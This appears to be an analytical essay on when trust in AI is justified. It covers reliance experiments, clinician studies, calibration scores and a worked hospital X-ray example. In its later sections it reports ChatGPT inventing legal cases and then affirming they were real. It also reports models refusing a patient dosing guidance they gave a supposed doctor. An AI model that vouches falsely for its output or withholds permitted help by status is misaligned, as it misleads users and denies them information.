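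You can trust a friend to take a parcel across town because you know them. A company that delivers parcels worldwide needs another basis for trust, because its customers will never meet most of the people who handle their parcels. Getting a loan once required a personal relationship with a banker, but now an algorithm can decide.

One of Schneier's examples complicates the first premise. Driving a taxi used to be dangerous, and Schneier credits Uber with making it safer, because its app tracks both driver and passenger and lets them rate each other. A star rating is a kind of reputation, so technology can help reputation spread among strangers. This works for taxi rides because passengers know by the end of the journey whether it went well. Patients whose X-rays have just been cleared cannot usefully rate the software, because those with a missed tumour feel as relieved as everyone else.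 Someone other than the patients has to follow them up and compare the results.

AI makes the problem of scale worse in some ways, because one version of a program can serve far more people than any doctor, and all its copies share the same faults. NIST notes that AI can increase the speed and scale of bias. Suppose 200 hospitals use the X-ray tool and each clears 50 images a day. If one cleared image in a thousand shows disease, ten patients a day receive a false all-clear. A second copy of the software would repeat these mistakes. Radiologists might miss as many cases, but they would not all miss the same ones, so a second radiologist often notices what the first overlooked.

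Developers also replace their software often. A family doctor changes slowly, so twenty years of good care are a fair guide to the next year of care. But a company can replace the X-ray tool overnight with a version that has the same name and makes different mistakes, and people may then misjudge the new version if they rely on the old one's record.

Copying also has advantages. Every hospital using the same version of a program can learn from one careful test of it, whereas a health service would have to assess 200 radiologists one at a time. Once the developer has fixed a fault, it can send the fix to all the hospitals. These advantages depend on someone testing the program and tracking its versions, so they support Schneier's conclusion that AI needs institutions and technical safeguards rather than stronger feelings of trust.

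Some of these safeguards protect what security engineers call integrity, which means that data and software are complete, correct and not improperly changed. Schneier expects most AI systems to face people with an interest in changing their results. For example, an employer facing lung disease claims might pay someone to alter X-rays before they reach the software. The software would then produce wrong reports, even if it had done well in tests.

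Schneier's distinction between interpersonal and social trust also shows how a campaign for more trust could do harm. People already confuse services with friends, and companies profit from this. Schneier thinks the confusion will grow because people talk to AI systems in ordinary language and tell them personal things. An assistant that recommends a hotel may be serving the user or a company that pays for recommendations, and its friendly manner makes it harder to tell which. A campaign that encouraged people to feel closer to such assistants would increase interpersonal trust in systems that can earn only social trust.

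Schneier does not expect the market to create social trust on its own, because companies can make more money by serving their own interests. He wants governments to require transparency, set minimum security standards, and impose penalties large enough to change behaviour. He argues that the rules should bind the people and companies who control AI, because a human is always responsible for what the AI does.

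### Trust in rules and authorities

People have to enforce rules, however. Auditors check accounts and the police investigate crimes, but O'Neill asks whether the auditors and the police are trustworthy. We would not need trust if we had complete guarantees, but because "all guarantees are incomplete", she concludes that every measure for making people keep their word ultimately depends on trust.

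Schneier could accept this, since laws are supposed to create social trust rather than abolish trust, but it limits what the scale argument shows. A patient who no longer has to trust the software directly must trust a regulator to have examined it properly. The regulator relies on the developer for honest test results, and if it only reads the developer's paperwork, the patient is still trusting the developer.

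In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), the computer scientists Bran Knowles and John Richards reply that members of the public do not have to judge individual AI systems. They need to trust only an authority that can impose sanctions on those who break the rules. This fits how people treat other dangerous technologies. Few airline passengers know anything about their aircraft's maintenance, but they believe that somebody checks the aircraft and can ground it.

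Knowles and Richards's proposal makes the public's task much smaller, because one authority can oversee thousands of systems. An authority's conduct is also easier to follow than a program's error rate. Newspapers can report that it fined a company or ordered hospitals to stop using a product. But a fine shows only that the authority acted on a fault it knew about, not how many others it missed. The public can also trust an authority that doesn't deserve it. If policymakers responded to the proposal by trying to raise trust in regulators, they would repeat the mistake of trying to raise trust in AI. O'Neill's tests of competence, honesty and reliability apply to regulators as well.

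Reinhardt points to democratic government, where checks and balances are a form of institutionalised distrust. Courts and parliaments watch ministers rather than assume they will behave well. Reinhardt thinks AI policy may need more of this distrust, such as binding standards and compulsory audits, rather than more trust. Reinhardt adds that calls for trust may sometimes be a way to avoid strict legislation.

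This also requires trust, but no single body has to carry all of it. The regulator watches the developer, and courts and journalists watch the regulator. A patient who trusts the whole arrangement is relying on them not to all fail at once, which is safer than relying on any one of them. It becomes less safe if they all depend on the same information from the developer. More checking is not always better, because badly designed audits can, as O'Neill warns, distract professionals from their work.

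### When distrust does harm

Governments have a serious reason to care about trust. If doctors and patients distrust a good diagnostic system, they may ignore its advice, and some patients will be worse off. Self-driving cars will not replace ordinary ones, however safe they become, if the public distrusts them. In a framework that Reinhardt quotes, the Australian government argues that AI could improve people's lives, the economy and the environment, but that citizens have to trust it before the country can enjoy these benefits. Kara, in an essay for the Technical University of Munich, adds that people may reject or fear even a highly trustworthy system.

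At the hypothetical hospital, some patients with cancer are waiting behind people with healthy lungs. If a tool could safely clear the people with healthy lungs and the hospital refused it out of prejudice, the patients with cancer would be diagnosed later than necessary.

This is a good argument for trusting systems that deserve it, but not for increasing trust in AI generally, because it assumes that the system works. O'Neill's aim already covers this case, since refusing to trust something trustworthy is a mistake by her standard, just as investing with Madoff was.

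The argument also assumes that people avoid AI because they distrust it. That is sometimes true, but some programmers use coding tools they distrust. A hospital might turn down the X-ray tool because of its price, or because nobody has settled who is liable for its errors. If so, a campaign to raise trust would not help.

Developers also cannot count on earning trust by making their systems trustworthy because, as Reinhardt points out, people may still decline to give it. Developers who expect good behaviour to bring them customers could be disappointed, which is one reason Reinhardt thinks binding standards may be a better incentive.

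A government that wanted higher trust figures would also be tempted by easy ways of raising them. People trust a system more readily when it has a human-sounding voice, though the voice is no evidence of how well the system works. Reinhardt holds that respecting people's freedom to make up their own minds means not luring them into trust, even when it would benefit them.

When people distrust a system, a government can begin by finding out why. If patients have heard that the X-ray tool misses disease in women, the hospital should test it on women's X-rays and publish the results. Good results would give patients a reason to change their minds. If the results confirm what patients heard, the hospital should stop using the tool on women until the developer has fixed it, even if trust in AI falls.

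## Does people's trust follow how reliable a system is?

O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy, which they can do only if their trust changes with how well a system performs. Researchers had reason to doubt that it does by the 1980s, when they noticed that people followed the advice of early computer aids even when it was clearly wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues, who trace this history, also describe accidents caused partly by operators trusting their control systems too little.

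Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, set out the standard account of this problem. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Misuse means relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse means rejecting it although it could do the job. They argue that trust matters most in guiding operators when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the system completely.

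AI researchers usually speak of over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what people do, which may not match how much they trust the system. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment that hinted at this gap. Information about an advice system gave people a better idea of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

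### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on whether people notice how accurate a chatbot is. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, by choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size.

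Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the chatbot's answer.

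In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did not. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to get this feedback or not. The chatbot's task was also harder in the third experiment. The fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot always had to argue for a wrong answer. The table shows how many participants adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

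| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Chatbot right in all four earlier conversations | Right in half | Wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied much less on a chatbot that had misled them, but without feedback the chatbot's record made no clear difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row is small enough to be chance, so it shows only that people failed to tell the bad adviser from the good one, not that they preferred the bad one.

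The 67% figure is also a cause for concern. These participants had good reason to trust the chatbot, because it had answered all four earlier questions correctly. But it got the fifth question wrong, and two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer. Participants in this experiment had been 95% sure of that answer, on average. A good record shows how often a system is right, but someone who relies only on that will still follow the system when it makes a mistake.

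In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback showed that the chatbot was wrong. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and become more trusting as the chatbot proved reliable. Confidence gave participants some protection against false arguments. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a participant who was 90% sure was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one, compared with about one point for a participant who was 50% sure. This is a weak defence, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

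In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the chatbot with human advisers by recruiting adults online and assigning some to persuade others. Everyone who received advice got feedback. Across all the conversations, they ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In the fifth conversation, a chatbot with a perfect record persuaded 90% of participants and one with a mixed record persuaded 55%. Human advisers with perfect records persuaded 51% and those with mixed records 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

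This does not mean that people would trust a chatbot over their doctor. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and they often had to defend an answer they had not chosen. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. The chatbot's messages were also about four times as long as theirs.

The results have other limitations. The first three experiments used students at one American university and did not pay them for correct answers, so participants may not have tried very hard. Each person had five short conversations in one sitting, whereas people may use a real assistant for years. The chatbot was also following instructions to mislead, and accidental errors might be easier or harder to spot. Only the fourth experiment had a broader sample, but everyone in it received feedback, so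 the finding that people cannot judge a chatbot without feedback comes only from students.

Radiologists know far more about X-rays than these students knew about physics, and they have more reason to be careful. But they also have to wait for feedback. They may not learn about a missed tumour until a year later, after reading thousands of other images.

### Scoring good and bad reliance

Counting how often people agree with a system is not enough to show how much they rely on it. A radiologist who agrees with an X-ray tool on 90% of images may be copying it, or may have reached the same conclusions independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two scores that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both avoid this problem by leaving out the cases where the person and the system agreed from the start.

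- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept their own answer.

Someone who always distinguished good advice from bad would score 1 on both. Suppose the invented hospital tries out its tool as an adviser before letting it clear images alone. A radiologist records a reading of each X-ray, looks at the tool's result, and then gives a final reading. In 100 cases the radiologist is wrong at first and the tool is right, and in 40 cases the reverse is true.

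| First reading | Tool's result | What the radiologist does | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the right answer | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the wrong answer (under-reliance) | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the right answer | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the wrong answer (over-reliance) | 30 |

The radiologist's relative AI reliance is 70/100 = 0.70, and their relative self-reliance is 10/40 = 0.25. The tool's advice corrects 70 wrong readings and makes 30 correct ones wrong, so the hospital gains a net 40 correct readings. But 30 patients have a wrong report they would not have had without the tool. If most of the new errors are missed tumours and most of the corrected ones were false alarms, the hospital may have done more harm than good.

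The net gain is also a poor measure of the radiologist's judgement. A radiologist who always switched to the tool's answer would correct 100 readings and spoil 40, for a net gain of 60, despite a relative self-reliance of zero. When a system is usually right, accepting all its answers can produce better totals than deciding badly which ones to accept.

The same habits can also do harm if the tool gets worse. Suppose there were 100 cases of each kind instead of 100 and 40. With the same two scores, the radiologist would correct 70 readings and spoil 75, so the hospital would be slightly better off without the tool. In general, the advice helps only if

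relative AI reliance × cases where only the AI is right > (1 − relative self-reliance) × cases where only the person is right.

For this radiologist, that means the tool must be right in at least 1.07 disagreements for every one the radiologist gets right. A hospital therefore needs to know the tool's error rate as well as the radiologist's two scores.

The scores work only if people commit to an answer before they see the advice. If the tool displays its result next to the image from the start, nobody can know what the radiologist would have decided alone. The scores also assume that every answer is right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot's answer can be partly correct, and that advice about someone's personal life may have no correct answer to compare it with.

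### Attempts to improve reliance

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and found 22 that met their criteria. In 20 of them, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. Seven of the 22 used simulated AI. The tasks included identifying birds, classifying hotel reviews and finding a way through a maze.

Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure over-reliance. Ten of the studies used a traditional definition, which counts over-reliance whenever a person ends up with the AI's wrong answer, even if they would have given the same answer alone. Another ten used Schemmer's scores, which leave out answers the person would have given anyway, and two measured how far the technology dominated the person's decision. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

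Efforts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. Second opinions helped, as did techniques that force people to think about the problem themselves. Showing people the AI's uncertainty had no effect, and neither did explaining its advice with examples. These are counts of studies, so they do not measure the size of the effects.

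Explanations can seem to help more than they do. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But the explanations seem to have made the advice more convincing without making people better at judging it. They made people more willing to follow the advice in general, with no clear difference between correct and incorrect advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

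### Doctors and nurses

Professionals might do better than crowd workers because they can check advice against their own knowledge, but an experiment with 27 radiologists found that experience gave only partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, which was run by Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while the most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong unusually often, so the figures can't be used to predict how often a real product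 would mislead radiologists.

Other doctors rarely change their answers on an AI's advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) asked 223 German dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI system's advice. The dermatologists had 15 years of experience on average. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

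If these dermatologists had followed the AI whenever they disagreed with it, they would have corrected all 1,384 errors and introduced 569 new ones. Instead, they avoided most of the harm the advice could have done but also lost most of its benefit. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. Some clinicians also overreact to an AI's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases where clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as they should have expected.

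A more recent study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), found a larger benefit. In it, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 written questions alone, then answered again after reading a chatbot's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. They switched to the right answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and the chatbot was right (relative AI reliance), and kept their right answer in 64.6% of the cases where the chatbot was wrong (relative self-reliance), so on average they were fairly good at telling good advice from bad.

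Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each source supported the chatbot's answer. When a physician had first answered correctly and the chatbot was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the chatbot, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions might explain part of the difference. Still, people usually advise chatbot users to check sources, and doing so may have led some of these physicians to drop a correct answer.

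The two studies of dermatologists differ too much to show why one group relied on AI so much more than the other. One used images and the other written questions, and only the chatbot supplied sources. Both studies together do show that a hospital cannot assume its doctors will rely on AI too much, or too little. If a hospital warned the dermatologists in Küper's study about over-reliance, they might ignore even more of the AI's good advice.

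Feedback corrects professionals' trust less well than Jones's experiments might suggest. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians judged AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Eleven recommendations were wrong, and participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. Overall, they accepted about two-thirds of the recommendations even though more than half were wrong, and their reported trust in the system fell only slightly.

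In this pilot study, Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants through a paid survey panel and did not check their qualifications. Half of the cases had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted a missing answer as a rejection, so the true acceptance rate may have been higher. The nurses and physicians also judged a new patient each time, whereas Jones's chatbot was always right, always wrong, or right in half of its early conversations. A system that is right about half the time is harder to learn from than one that is always wrong.

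### What a trust questionnaire can show

Choudhury and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted each recommendation. Participants trusted the wrong ones less, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. Jones and colleagues found a similar gap between stated trust and behavior. Students who had learned that their chatbot was wrong four times in a row rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them had just followed it in the last conversation.

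These people went ahead even though they had noticed that something was wrong. People can also follow a mistaken AI after making a correct diagnosis themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast images alongside AI estimates of cancer risk, some of which were wrong. When trainees classified an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases.

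Questionnaires can help predict behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system were more likely to follow its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. A hospital may be able to use such a questionnaire to find out whether its radiologists are likely to ignore a new tool. It could not use the answers to identify which radiologists would catch the tool's mistakes, because someone who follows all advice and someone who follows only good advice may give the same answers.

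Questionnaires may also reveal problems that don't show in people's behaviour. In Jones's second experiment, where nobody received feedback, students followed the good and bad chatbots equally often but estimated that the good one had made fewer errors. If radiologists report falling trust in the X-ray tool but keep accepting its results, the hospital should ask them what they have seen. Their answers are a reason to look for errors, but the hospital still needs to count the errors.

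To find out whether radiologists use the tool's advice safely, the hospital would have to test them. It could give them old X-rays with known diagnoses, including some that the tool gets wrong, and calculate their two reliance scores. High scores would support using the tool as an adviser. They would be weak evidence for letting it clear images alone, because even a radiologist with perfectly calibrated trust cannot correct a report on an X-ray they never see.

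## When is trust in an AI system justified?

Because no radiologist will see the X-rays the tool clears, the hospital needs good reason to believe the tool makes very few mistakes. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means for someone's trust to depend on what a system can actually do.

### Trust that follows ability

Jacovi and colleagues argue that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep some contract, and that developers should state the contract explicitly. Even "I trust the model to be correct" leaves unclear which cases the trust covers. They imagine a model that is right half the time, no better than guessing, and an explanation that reveals it is right more often about some groups of people than others. If the model scores loan applicants, a loan officer who learns this can use it for the groups it is more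 often right about and ignore it for the rest, even though the model itself is no more accurate than before.

A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. An X-ray tool might be able to keep a contract to find tumours in adults but not one to keep patients' images secret. A person trusts the system if they believe it can keep the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Trust by this definition requires risk, so experimenters learn little about it by asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task.

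Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would change if the system became better or worse at keeping the contract while everything else stayed the same. A well-funded developer can afford both an accurate model and an attractive interface, so the two often go together. But someone who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so their trust is unwarranted even if the model is good.

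Researchers can test for this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The students who got no feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments would fail this test, because they relied on good and bad chatbots about equally. The hospital could run the same test on its radiologists with old X-rays and a deliberately weakened copy of the tool.

Warranted trust can come from a system's observable reasoning or from its observed behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues compare the first to trusting a doctor who cites respected studies, and the second to trusting a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses.

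Trust based on reasoning requires the user to understand how the system actually reached its answer and to find that the process matches their own idea of good reasoning. A radiologist might gain such trust on seeing that a diagnostic tool responds to shadows in the lung, and lose it on seeing that the tool responds to a label in the corner of the image. Patients who do not know what a radiologist looks for cannot gain this trust, however clear the explanation.

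Trust based on a system's behaviour is trust in the evaluation of that behaviour. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, records of the system in use, or tests on cases with known answers. Records of use are realistic, but they may not show which answers were right, especially if nobody rereads the cleared X-rays. Tests do show this, but the test cases may differ from the hospital's future patients. A good test result supports the contract only if the known answers are correct, the cases resemble those to come, and the score measures what the contract specifies.

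This account leaves out most patients' situation. Jacovi and colleagues regard trusting a system because you trust its developer as a form of trust between people, and they do not think their definition of "warranted" applies to it. A patient who has never heard of the X-ray tool trusts the hospital, and whether that trust is a good idea depends on what evidence the hospital has about the tool.

### Warranted and justified trust

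Justified trust depends on evidence available to the person who trusts or to someone checking for them. Jacovi and colleagues report that sociologists instead call trust between people justified if nobody betrayed it. Three hypothetical hospitals illustrate how trust can be justified in one sense but not the other.

The first hospital tests the tool on thousands of its own images, and independent radiologists find an error rate well below the hospital's limit. By chance, the test included few of the faint tumours that the tool tends to miss, and its true error rate is above the limit. The tool later clears an X-ray that shows a tumour. The hospital's trust was justified, because it had good evidence and drew a sensible conclusion. But the trust was not warranted, because the tool could not meet the contract, and so an ability to meet it cannot have caused the trust. One missed tumour would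 not by itself show that the tool falls short, because a contract can allow some errors, such as four in 10,000 images.

The manager of the second hospital buys the tool after an impressive demonstration on images that the salesperson chose. The tool turns out to be excellent, but the manager was lucky, and the trust was neither warranted nor justified.

At the third hospital, the salesperson has seen the developer's secret test results and sounds more confident when the results are good. The manager is influenced by this confidence without realising it. If the tool were worse, the salesperson would sound less sure and the manager would trust the tool less, so the trust is warranted. But the manager could not tell a patient or a court what the evidence was, and nobody else at the hospital can examine it.

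| What the hospital's trust rests on | Caused by the tool's ability (warranted) | Supported by evidence (justified) | Not betrayed (the sociologists' sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful test with an unlucky sample | No | Yes | No |
| An impressive demonstration of a good tool | No | No | Yes |
| A salesperson whose confidence follows secret test results | Yes | No | Yes |

Some philosophers would disagree about the third hospital. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, holds that a degree of belief in a system's trustworthiness is justified if it comes from a reliable way of assessing systems, one that usually brings people's beliefs into line with the facts. If the manager is good at reading salespeople, the belief could be justified on this account. That may be fair to the manager, but it is little use to patients, who bear the consequences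 and cannot check the manager's instincts. A hospital that relies on a tool on patients' behalf should have evidence it can show them.

Evidence is also easy to confuse with trustworthiness. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026), an essay, quotes a definition that calls an entity trustworthy if sufficient evidence supports its claim to be. By that definition, an excellent tool that nobody has tested is not trustworthy. It seems better to say that the tool may well be trustworthy, but nobody is justified yet in trusting it.

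### Does anyone have to understand the system?

Modern AI systems are hard to understand even for the people who build them. If justified trust required understanding, we could not justifiably trust most of these systems. According to computational reliabilism, trust can be justified without understanding. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed this theory for computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs.

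Durán describes three kinds of evidence for reliability: how well the algorithm performs technically, how well it fits established scientific knowledge, and how well it survives debate and testing by others. People judge microscopes in much the same way. They rely on the laws of optics used to build the instrument, on what trained users can see through it, and on a scientific community that accepts or rejects their observations.

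Durán argues that accuracy alone does not justify trust in an AI system. The main example is a 2016 program that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. When its developers retrained it on random labels as a check, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still holds that no one could justifiably believe its classifications, because the developers ignored everything that psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime.

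This verdict is right, but Durán's theory doesn't easily support it. If the program could pick out criminals 95% of the time, it would be reliable by Durán's definition. A better explanation is that it was accurate at a different task. The photographs of "criminals" showed people whom the police wanted or courts had convicted, which is not the same as people who have committed crimes. Scientific knowledge and outside criticism help reveal such gaps between what a test measured and the conclusions drawn from it.

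Computational reliabilism explains why the hospital does not need to understand the tool. A more practical weakness of the theory is that it does not specify how reliable the tool must be, so the hospital has to decide that for itself. A tool that gets 99% of its clearances right produces true outputs most of the time, but if it clears 10,000 images, 100 patients get a false all-clear. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the three kinds of evidence when they conflict.

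In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) goes further and argues that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen argues that people instead need to be able to run the model whenever they like, on any inputs they choose. A contract in Shen's sense concerns how a model behaves, which people can find out by running it. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Understanding alone isn't enough, since people don't accept a new drug on theoretical grounds alone, and programmers test complex software even after reading the code. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned readers that some of his code might contain bugs because he had proved it correct but never run it.

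Explanations can also mislead. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Bigdeli et al., 2025) warns that a developer can use explanations to make an unfair system look fair. Shen cites experiments in which people were worse at correcting a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked. Someone who relies on an explanation also has to ask whether it is accurate.

The claim that interpretability is not sufficient is convincing, at least for complex systems, but running the model is sufficient only in principle. Shen partly concedes this by admitting that it can take enormous effort. A hospital can run the X-ray tool only on the images it has. Shen also assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input. The hospital can insist on this for its X-ray tool, but usually not for a chatbot whose developer keeps updating it.

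Durán describes a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate because the care these patients received had kept their risk low, but doctors assumed that the predictions compared patients who got the same care. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores would take that care away. Tests on past records would be unlikely to reveal the problem, since the asthmatic patients in those records had received the care. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the network's risk scores might notice the problem at once.

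Shen could rightly reply that the hospital stated the wrong contract and should have asked about patients who receive the same care. But people sometimes discover that kind of mistake by looking inside the model. Shen agrees that interpretability is especially good at exposing flaws, such as an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by looking for spoons. Understanding how a system works therefore provides useful evidence, particularly against trusting it, though trust can be justified without that understanding.

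### Systems that show their limits

A user cannot tell from an average error rate whether a particular answer is wrong. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) therefore ask what a person needs in order to rely on a particular output. They take accuracy for granted and add three conditions. The system must communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest its outputs, and treat users and affected people as credible sources of knowledge, whatever their identity or status. Doing well on one condition does not make up for falling short on another.

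In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a document that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered that they were. In tests, tools made for legal research also gave fabricated or badly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. A link to a source helps little if checking it takes hours of legal work.

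The third condition matters for a hospital chatbot. One study gave AI models the same medical problems, worded as either a patient's or a doctor's question, and the models gave fuller guidance to the supposed doctors. In one example, the supposed psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while the patient with the same problem was told only to see a professional. Karnatak and colleagues argue that the patient had no way to tell whether this cautious-sounding refusal meant the model lacked the information or was withholding it.

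All three conditions seem useful, but reliance probably does not always require them. Doctors reasonably rely on an electrocardiogram machine that does not indicate its own limits, because other people have established those limits. Karnatak and colleagues partly avoid this objection by restricting their framework to generative AI and other systems whose outputs people treat as evidence or advice. The framework arguably covers the X-ray tool, since a family doctor will take its reports as authoritative.

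Nobody is reviewing the image when the tool clears it, so nobody can inspect the tool's reasoning at that moment, but the hospital can still meet much of the demand in other ways. It can have the tool send images to radiologists when its confidence is low or the image is of a kind it was not built for. The hospital can also label the report as written by software and let the patient or family doctor ask for a radiologist to read the image.

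People may not inspect an AI system's output even when they can. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more tended to make less use of the evidence behind its advice. The correlation was weak (−0.29), but it suggests that the people who most need to check may be the least likely to do so. Inspection is therefore useful alongside evidence about error rates, but it is a poor replacement for that evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) calls for both, arguing that people should defer to a system only if it has proved reliable in the relevant field and is open about its limitations. It is reasonable to refuse to defer to a system without these qualities, and doing so doesn't necessarily reflect a fear of new technology.

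### A claim that others can check

"We trust the X-ray tool" is too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. A claim of justified trust becomes checkable when it states who relies on the system, which version, for which task, in which context, at what maximum error rate, on what evidence, checked by whom, and until when. For the X-ray tool, it might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example for the X-ray tool |
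|---|---|
| Who relies | The hospital, on behalf of its patients |
| Which version | Version 4.2, with the settings used in the test |
| Which task | Reporting a chest X-ray as normal if it shows nothing that needs treatment or follow-up; healed rib fractures count as normal |
| Which context | Adults referred by family doctors, with images from the hospital's two current X-ray machines |
| Maximum error rate | Four in 10,000 cleared images show disease that needed treatment or follow-up |
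| On what evidence | A silent trial on this hospital's patients, in which radiologists read every image the tool would have cleared, and regular rechecks of a random sample since then |
| Checked by whom | Radiologists from another hospital, whom the developer does not pay |
| Until when | For 12 months, or until the software, the machines or the patients change, or the rechecks suggest that the error rate is too high |

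The error rate needs care because developers and hospitals can count errors differently. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays show disease, and the tool clears 5,000 images, including two that show disease. It has missed 0.2% of the diseased images, but only 0.04% of its clearances are wrong. Both figures are correct, but the hospital's claim uses the second because the hospital is deciding whether to recheck images that the tool has cleared.

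A tool with a low overall error rate can also work badly for one group of patients. If the tool makes four errors in 10,000 clearances, it just meets the limit. But if all four are among the 1,000 cleared images of women over 70, the rate for those women is 0.004, ten times the limit. The hospital should therefore set a limit for each important group as well as an overall limit. Small groups will need separate testing, because it takes thousands of images to show that an error rate is this low.

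The expiry date matters because a system's trustworthiness can change after the test. Ferrario distinguishes the developer's estimate of trustworthiness, made during design, from the system's actual trustworthiness, which tends to fall as patients, treatments and equipment change. Users cannot see either directly and usually cannot repeat the developer's tests. They depend on certificates and audits by others, so the claim has to name who did the checking.

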